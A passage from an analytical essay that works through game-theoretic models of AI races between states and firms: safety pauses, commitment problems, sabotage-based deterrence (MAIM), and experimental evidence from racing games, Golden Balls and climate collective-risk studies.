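Here *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and *Q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For equal states, these formulas give:

| | Only racing is stable | Both outcomes are stable | Only a mutual pause is stable |
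|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

A smaller advantage for the winner favours a pause because losing hurts less. Greater uncertainty also favours one, because cutting safety then does less to raise a state's chance of winning. When σ is 0.2, for example, a state that races alone raises its chance from 50 per cent to only 68 per cent.

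These thresholds are less exact than they look. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes. The surveys did not cover how much racing adds to the danger, and in the model a pause carries no danger.

The result also depends on states having only two options, a full pause or a full race. Suppose *C* is 2, so that a mutual pause is stable in the model. A state that could cut its safety by 5 points would win 62 per cent of the time and get a payoff of 0.53, more than the 0.50 from pausing. If states could make such small cuts, a mutual pause would be stable only when *C* is about 4 or more. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding an intermediate option in later work. They defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, which may be true of a treaty but seems less true of everyday supervision of developers.

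Their "moratorium" is also not quite a ban, because somebody still builds superintelligence while both states pause. A state that pauses alone therefore has some chance of a safe win, and the zone in which only a mutual pause is stable depends on that chance. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, it would face the rival's 15 per cent risk whatever it did, and it would always do better to race as well, as in the RAND game.

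### When one state is ahead

When the capability gap is 0.2, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the other state races, it still wins 62 per cent of the time.

Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has a good chance of winning safely and a lot to lose from a disaster, while the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for this situation, in which the laggard takes advantage of the leader's restraint.

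When one state has a clear lead, both pause if *C* is above 3.6. They need no particular trust, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard knows it. Equally matched states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but a lack of trust may prevent one until *C* passes 8.9. A clear lead therefore raises the level of danger at which a mutual pause becomes possible, but lowers the level at which it is assured. This result depends on both states agreeing about who is ahead, and they may not.

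### Why higher stakes alone predict neither outcome

As in the RAND game, raising all the stakes in proportion changes nothing, because *C* is a ratio. For equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1:

| Value of a safe win | Value of a disaster | *C* | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −50 | 5 | Both outcomes |
| 100 | −500 | 5 | Both outcomes |
| 100 | −50 | 0.5 | Only racing |
| 10 | −500 | 50 | Only a mutual pause |

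The states face the same choice in the second row as in the first, with ten times as much at stake. So a report that AI will be more powerful than expected could lead to more racing or less, depending on whether it makes leaders think mainly of what they could win or of what everyone could lose.

The winner's advantage fits into the same comparison because both thresholds depend only on *W*/(1 + *C*), which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In each of the first two rows of the table of thresholds, only racing is stable if enmity is above about 0.39, and only a mutual pause is stable if it is below about 0.10. So the model of Roussel and colleagues is consistent with the one in which rivals cut safety, and describes what happens when enmity is low and safety is all or nothing.

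The ratio result holds only if every payoff grows in proportion, but some losses and expenses stay fixed as the stakes rise. Katzke and Futerman expect that states would let inspectors learn some military secrets because a treaty on superintelligence would be worth so much to them. Higher stakes could therefore make inspections worthwhile even if the ratio stayed the same. Higher stakes could just as easily make the expense of a crash programme seem trivial.

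### Firms that can watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment, and each sees how capable the other is. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a fixed rate that the firms cannot affect. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but whenever it is above, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time.

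A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Let α be 2, β be 1 and the speed of safety, *g*, be 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, is constant above the threshold. There are then three regimes:

| Hazard | Racing at all times | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | An equilibrium | Cannot last |
| **0.5 to 1** | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
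| **Above 1** | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the upper is (1 − *g*)α. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh do not say how long that is in years.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace, meaning they keep to the speed of safety. Each racing firm gains capability faster by 0.5. Its own progress adds 1 to the growth rate of its profit and its rival's progress subtracts 0.5, so the net gain is 0.5. If the hazard is larger than 0.5, both firms are better off pacing.

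The upper cutoff concerns a leading firm whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the speed of safety for a while, it loses the full 1 in growth, with no slowdown by its rival to offset the loss. The leader therefore gains by slowing only if the hazard is above 1. Between the cutoffs, each firm wants both to pace but would rather race than pace alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start.

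Fudenberg and Koh show that, above the upper cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium and that pacing is one. Other equilibria may exist, so they do not show that firms must end up pacing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Fiercer competition can also make pacing easier. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms that race together mostly cancel out each other's gains. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a larger winner's advantage makes a pause harder. In that model, a state can race against a cautious rival without drawing a response, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms see a rival speed up and respond at once.

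Under pacing in this model, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader keeps to the safety threshold and lets it catch up. Both then advance together. A trailing company moving at full speed therefore does not prove that pacing has failed. The leader's behaviour is better evidence, especially once its rival has caught up.

### A leader far ahead of safety

Pacing can fail even when the danger is great, if the firms start too late. When the leader is well above the safety threshold, its existing systems remain dangerous after it pauses, until safety catches up. If the wait is long, the leader keeps racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth for protection that it may not survive to benefit from.

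The point of no return can come early. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, two equally capable firms will wait for safety to catch up only if their capability is ahead of it by less than about 0.04 units. At full speed, they would pass that limit in less than a tenth of a unit of time. A higher constant hazard extends the limit a little but does not remove it, since firms far enough ahead of safety face the same hazard whether they pause or race.

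This result depends on what causes the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that disaster comes from developing more capable systems rather than from having them. A firm that stops can then keep its profits without further risk, provided its rival stops too. If both firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they always stop at or before a certain level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. The argument extends to more than two firms.

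Real systems probably pose both kinds of danger. Gan assumes that half the hazard at full speed comes from using models of a given capability and half from training stronger ones. In his main case, a slowdown reduces the hazard because it gives safety research more time to produce results before each new level of capability. But if the danger came only from models in use and did not grow with capability, going slower would just prolong it. So even a large danger gives a firm reason to hold back only if doing so reduces the danger soon enough to matter to that firm.

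### Hidden models and doubts about a rival

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, rivals cannot see the model, and it yields no profit and causes no danger. A firm can therefore abandon pacing and build up a lead before its rival finds out. The rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead.

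Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. With the same parameters as before, the longest lag is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. For scale, a racing firm's own progress would raise its profit by about 70 per cent in 0.27 units of time. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a firm's internal research could shorten the lag.

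In *Racing to Ruin*, the trouble is that each firm would like to stop second. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps. But suppose each firm also suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. The outcome then depends on how much they trust each other:

- With little trust, they race until disaster in every equilibrium.
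- With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster.
- With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster news can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and so neither wants to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news travels fast enough.

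Fudenberg and Koh open that paper with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. A player in a trust dilemma would say this, but it is also easy to say when nobody expects the others to stop.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how rivals' incomplete information about each other's capabilities affects their investment in safety, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Roussel and colleagues cite it to support their own findings that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly level and that restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. They also expect that states would be more willing to pause if they were less sure who was ahead. So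 evidence that a firm has slowed down may encourage restraint even where news of a close race discourages it.

### Where the shared assumptions may fail

Most of these models assume that both players see the same danger. In the earlier example, where only one country was frightened, the result was a race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the frightened country can instead pause alone, giving up much of its chance of winning for a small reduction in risk. Suppose one of two equal states puts *C* at 10 and the other puts it at 1. The first pauses and the second races. The first state's chance of winning is then 18 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in a mutual race, while the chance of disaster falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. If the first state put *C* at 5, it would race too.

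Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising on all sides. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are fair evidence that more people worry about the danger. But none of them required a state to slow down, so they are weak evidence of how *C* compares with decision-makers' thresholds.

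The models also treat each state or firm as one player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years and may put short-term advantage above the country's long-term interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a player that cares less about the future is harder to keep to a safe pace if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes later.

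A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a reason not to build superintelligence, but the few people who would hold that power could see it as a reason to go ahead. Founders' interests may likewise differ from their company's if they expect to gain far more from success than its staff or shareholders would.

Finally, in these models, a disaster harms both players alike. That assumption is plausible for an AI that escapes all human control, but less so for other dangers that writers cite as reasons for restraint. Misuse of AI by the winner, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include among the catastrophic risks, would mainly harm everyone else, so for a rival it is one of the harms of coming second and a reason to race. A preventive war would harm both sides, but a state that expected to fare better than its rival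 might still threaten one.

Rivals may not expect an accident to harm them equally. If a racing state expected its own AI's failure to harm it only half as much as its rival, it would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone only once the harm to the rival exceeded about 3.2 times the value of a safe win. With equal harm, the threshold would be about 1.6 times.

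## Why a decisive lead is hard to bargain over

In the models above, what the winner and loser get is fixed before the race begins. But a state with a decisive lead, one large enough to give it lasting dominance over its rivals, would decide the loser's share after the race and could change it at any time. So rivals may fail to reach a deal even if they agree about every danger.

Political scientists know this difficulty mainly as a puzzle about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that because war is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. They may hide their strength and resolve from each other to get a better deal. Or they may face a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have the power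 and the motive to break it.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 every year, and each values next year's pie at 90 per cent of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so all the pies together are worth 10. The winner of a war would get every pie from then on, but each side would lose 0.1 a year for ever, or 1 in total. One state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its rival expects a breakthrough next year that will cut that chance to 5 per cent.

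| | Threatened state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight now** | 4 | 4 |
| **Split every pie evenly** | 5 | 5 |
| **Wait, then accept the rival's terms** | 1 | 9 |

Both states would rather split every pie evenly than fight. But after the breakthrough the rival could get 8.5 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 5. It could even take everything without a war, because the other state, with a 5 per cent chance of winning, would expect fighting to leave it worse off than getting nothing. The most the rival can credibly offer now is the whole of this year's pie, worth 1. So the threatened state fights now, and each state ends up with 4 instead of 5.

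In Fearon's model, the threatened state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the total cost of war to the threatened state and δ is the discount factor. The left side is 0.355 here and the right side is 0.01. A fall from 50 to 43 per cent would already be enough, which seems too easy. It happens because the rising state in this model squeezes out every concession it can.

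*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more demanding condition, under which bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 3.65 and peace saves 2, so the states still fight. But under this condition, war becomes unavoidable only when the threatened state's chance falls to about 23 per cent.

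The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the threatened state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 per cent in equal steps over ten years, it could get about 4.2 by waiting a year, compared with 4 from fighting, and waiting would remain better in every later year. A sudden technical breakthrough is therefore harder to bargain over than slow economic growth, even if both lead to the same balance of power.

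The threatened state need not expect an attack or suspect its rival of bad intentions. In Fearon's account, what it fears is the peace it would have to accept later. His example is the growth of Russian power before 1914, which alarmed Germany and Austria. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger Austria would have had to put up with a more assertive Russian policy, and everyone could see that. (Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war.)

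Tan's proposal that the winner share the prize runs into the same trouble, since nobody could make the winner pay.

War is only one possible response, and an unattractive one between nuclear powers. If each side lost more than 0.4 a year by fighting, the threatened state in the example would do better to wait and take its 1. It would still have good reason to try something less damaging, such as racing to make the breakthrough first. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic and describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state gets superintelligence.

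Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. If the rival shared enough of its breakthrough to keep the threatened state's chance at 45 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 4.15 and the reason to fight would disappear. With AI, this could mean sharing models or computing power with a competitor, which might also spread any dangers they carry.

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a stag hunt "if coordination were really the only problem". If he is right, the United States and China should be able to resolve a pure trust dilemma through talks. If talks keep failing, the more likely explanation would be a commitment problem or a disagreement about how great the danger is.

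### Defences that look like threats

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, was less confident that states could solve a stag hunt. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and each side may doubt that the other understands the situation. States also face what he calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony.

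Jervis thinks the severity of the dilemma depends on two things:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still find security |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

AI seems to belong in the top row. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running safety tests or training a more powerful system, so a government that had slowed down would struggle to prove it. Export controls on chips are just as ambiguous, since a country can impose them to protect itself or to hold a rival back. It is less clear which column AI belongs in.

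Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would waste their money but be no less safe. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would. Tan's model leaves out the same possibility.

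Openness would help with the security dilemma but much less with the commitment problem. Even if inspectors could establish what a data centre is doing today, they could not establish what its owner would do with a decisive lead five years from now.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, was fairly relaxed about trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, insisted on a right to intervene in other states' affairs.

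### Whether a treaty could survive

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would leave no such margin of safety. In his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, he argues that a government that recognizes the dangers of AI will also recognize that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good. The government would thus be tempted to break a treaty because of the same belief that made it want one.

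Aschenbrenner compares an AI treaty with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. But in a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a secret crash programme could give a country an enormous edge. He calls this danger "breakout".

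Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. An American-led coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argues that if automated researchers compressed decades of military progress into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If progress were even faster, a few months might be enough.

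This case for breakout counts the prize and the loss from coming second but leaves out the shared danger. A country that broke a treaty would have to develop superintelligence in a hurry and in secret, which is probably the most dangerous way to do it. In the final version of the game from *Against racing to AGI*, a player does worse by racing against a cautious rival than by holding back too. Only leaders who expect to control what they build would be tempted to break out. Aschenbrenner warns of extreme safety risks, so his argument works only if leaders fear a rival's breakout more than those risks. Some may, especially if they think their own engineers are better.

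His nuclear comparison also suggests that a more stable treaty would have to leave both countries strong enough that a few months of cheating could not put either at the other's mercy. This might be possible while AI is still well short of superintelligence, and harder later.

### Whether a lead buys caution

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years rather than seek a treaty. They could then use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, they would almost certainly not pause. Other work partly supports him. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead lets the leading team take more precautions, and Roussel and colleagues find that a state with a clear lead may pause while the laggard races.

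Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

This kind of promise fails in the worked example. China would have to rely on the goodwill of a country that could later ignore it. Aschenbrenner answers that by then China would have no better option. But China would see that moment coming and could act first. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it pulls away, and hopes a timely offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage.

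Jervis also argues that a state that becomes secure by being stronger than everyone else can exploit other states, so they arm themselves and cooperate less. He thinks cooperation works best when a state could survive being cheated but would still suffer if cooperation broke down. A long lead protects the leader from the effects of being cheated but removes much of its reason to cooperate.

The leader must also be willing to stop and let its lead shrink. A government that has raced for years out of fear of China might not believe, at the critical moment, that it is far enough ahead to stop. Building a lead also requires moving faster than the rival, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. Chinese leaders could make the same argument for a Chinese lead. The case for a safe lead is therefore stronger as advice to a country that already has one than as a reason to start racing.

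### Restraint through threats of sabotage

High stakes might also lead rivals to threaten each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that builds superintelligence may dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Either outcome endangers the rivals, so they have reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should see much point in starting.

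The sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes. *Against racing to AGI* does not count MAIM as racing, because it would slow both sides down. One advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that neither side has to trust the other's promises, as long as each can still stop the other's project.

MAIM is partly a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. But a state's willingness to sabotage a project is not enough to deter its rival from starting one. Suppose that an even balance is worth 5 to each state, that a breakthrough would leave its owner with 9 and the other with 1, and that an act of sabotage costs each side 1. Then what happens depends on how likely the sabotage is to work:

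| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Threatened state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 25%** | Does nothing | Builds |
| **25% to 75%** | Sabotages the project | Builds anyway |
| **Above 75%** | Would sabotage the project | Holds back |

In the middle row, high stakes lead to conflict instead of restraint. The shared danger can shrink the range in which this happens. If fear of losing control reduced the breakthrough's value to its owner from 9 to 7, a 50 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter an attempt to build it.

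Critics of MAIM, including analysts at RAND, have raised problems with detection, thresholds and escalation. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack, sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its superintelligence. A state must therefore know how far the rival has got, and a secret algorithmic advance may be hard to detect from outside. If sabotage often came too late, its chance of success would fall, perhaps from the value in the table's bottom row to the value in the middle row.

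Deterrence also requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack. The trigger is fairly clear in nuclear doctrine, but AI improves step by step, and no single step has to look like a bid for dominance. A state might attack an ordinary commercial project if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for certainty. Even a well-timed attack could lead to war, particularly if missiles hit a nuclear power's territory.

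AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping MAIM stable through clear rules on escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and building data centres away from cities. These measures partly address each of the criticisms. But openness helps a rival choose its targets, and a government that wanted to protect its lead would resist being open.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Jervis describes a similar danger in nuclear strategy, where a country that could protect its cities would threaten the nuclear balance because it could attack without fear of retaliation. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories might therefore look to China like preparation for a breakout.

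### Whether a lead would last

All these arguments weaken if a lead in AI would not be decisive. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that the contest has no finish line and that AI knowledge leaks too easily for anyone to stay far ahead. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

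Rivals can also train their models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite a report by the American developer Anthropic that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer that races ahead may therefore help its competitors catch up.

Some technologies do stay exclusive. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than research findings. AI depends on all three to some extent, so a country might keep a lead in computing power after losing its lead in ideas.

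Leaks weaken the commitment problem if they keep shifts in power small. In the example above, the threatened state has no reason to fight if its chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 per cent. But if leaks only shorten a large lead, the leader has a reason to use it quickly. Suppose the breakthrough gives the rival a 95 per cent chance of winning for one year, after which the two states are equal again. The rival can get 8.5 by fighting during that year, but at most 6.4 by letting the advantage pass. Arbel and Tokson also see this danger, and say that a country could win an arms race for good only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or forcing it into permanent submission.

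They doubt that AI would make this possible, since many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with AI. They also doubt that a self-improving system would give its owner a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. But they concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. A paper on international security from OpenAI treats both questions as important, and lists capability thresholds that could overturn deterrence and the ways an advantage erodes.

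The four months between o1 and R1 can support either side, because how much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If a country's AI capability doubled every year, a four-month lead would put it about 26 per cent ahead of a rival on the same path. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make it 16 times as capable. So evidence that rivals have caught up within months does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects progress to become much faster. It does show that a lead of the length he considers potentially decisive was not decisive at the pace of 2024.

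## Experiments, crisis games and surveys

Researchers have checked parts of the models by paying volunteers to play simplified races, having people act out AI crises, and asking the public what it wants. A government or a company might respond differently from these people.

### A race between two strangers

The closest test is an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The paper analysed the choices of 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were South African. Pairs of strangers acted as rival companies in a technology race.

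In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, while the rival got 0.6. Each player got 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But players who won or tied, and only those players, could suffer a "setback" and lose every point they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

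From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both higher maximums. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but its summary table and statistical models support these figures.) The small gap is not statistically significant once Fernández Domingos and Han account for the make-up of the groups and paired players' influence on each other.

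They had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They also expected a person's general taste for risk to affect how they raced. To measure it, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. That choice did not predict how participants raced.

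It seems odd that a 90 per cent risk deterred people so little, but under these rules a small amount of recklessness was cheap. In a race of nine rounds, the average length that the rules imply, a player could expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
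| **60%** | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, choosing Unsafe every time would be foolish, but choosing it once against a Safe rival would win the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk. The rival can do the same, and the first player then needs another Unsafe move to regain the lead. For the same reason, a mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is fragile if states can make small cuts to safety.

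The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. In the simplest model that includes this predictor, it multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by 2.4, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The effect was much weaker, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

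The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. The effect is barely statistically significant in one of their models (p = 0.048, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) and not significant in another that differs only in leaving out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Even the more favourable estimate is modest. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent.

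The pattern also depended on the player's last choice. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, while those who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to repeat it if they were ahead. So the experiment only weakly supports the models in which laggards take the biggest risks.

The experiment also leaves open the main dispute, which is whether people take more risks for a bigger prize, or fewer when a disaster would ruin both sides. The prize was the same for every pair, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could lose a few pounds, whereas a company's board has advisers, lawyers and much more to lose.

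### Playing for larger sums

People might behave differently if the prize mattered more to them. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studies this using *Golden Balls*, a British television game show that ran from 2007 to 2009. At the end of each episode, two finalists secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything. If both stole, neither got anything.

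This is nearly a prisoner's dilemma, since stealing never pays less than splitting and pays more if the other finalist splits. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a finalist who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting, because they will leave with nothing either way.

The study covers 574 finalists in 287 episodes. Their jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a median of £4,300. Jackpot size depended heavily on chance, so the finalists who played for large sums were probably similar people to those who played for small ones.

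Overall, 53 per cent of finalists chose to split. The share fell from 73 per cent for jackpots of up to £500 to about 45 per cent for larger ones, and van den Assem and colleagues detected no further change above £1,500. Both finalists split in 31 per cent of episodes, and both stole in 25 per cent.

The flat part of this pattern agrees with the models. A bigger jackpot raises every payoff in proportion, which, as shown earlier, should not affect whether rivals cooperate. To explain the drop at the lower end, van den Assem and colleagues suggest that some finalists would give up a small sum, but not a large one, to look decent on television. Leaders may also have reasons for restraint that don't grow with the prize, such as their reputation abroad, and a valuable enough technology could outweigh those reasons. On the show, though, cooperation levelled off at 45 per cent rather than falling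 to zero.

Whether a sum seemed small depended on the setting. £500 was more than the median British weekly wage at the time, but finalists seem to have compared it with what they might have won. In the early episodes, doubling the highest possible jackpot raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points, even if the actual jackpot stayed the same. This effect faded as contestants had more chances to watch earlier episodes and learn what a normal jackpot was. So the size of a prize may matter less than how it compares with expectations, which would make it harder to predict behaviour from estimates of what AI will be worth.

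According to the review by van den Assem and colleagues, most earlier experiments found that the size of the stakes did not affect how people treated each other. This held even in poorer countries, where researchers could afford to offer sums worth several months' wages. The exception is bargaining games, where people seem more willing to accept an unfair share if the total is large. Studies of an American game show with average stakes of about $3,500 also found almost no effect, but a Dutch show provided some evidence that larger sums make people cooperate more.

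*Golden Balls* also let finalists talk before they chose. About half promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who made no promise. Hearing a promise did not make the other finalist any more likely to split. But finalists whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them from the show were about 21 points less likely to split, though only 28 finalists were in this position.

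If governments behave similarly, a rival's statement about AI safety will change little, even if it is sincere. But the finalists were strangers who would never play each other again. Governments deal with each other for decades and can punish a broken promise, so their promises may be more credible. The show also carried no risk of disaster, since the worst outcome was going home with nothing.

### A loss that everyone shares

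Experiments on climate change add the danger of a shared loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each of 180 students and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all risked losing it.

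The researchers told each group how large this risk was. The first two columns of amounts below follow from the rules, and the last column gives the result:

| Risk if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

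The view that higher stakes encourage cooperation predicts this pattern. Students were better off keeping their money when the danger was small, and they mostly failed to reach the target. They paid much more when the danger was large, and even the groups that failed came close.

But half of the groups facing the highest risk still failed, although success was worth five times as much to each student as doing nothing. In a trust dilemma, people can know that everyone would gain from cooperation without knowing who will pay for it. Some students presumably held back, hoping the others would contribute the rest.

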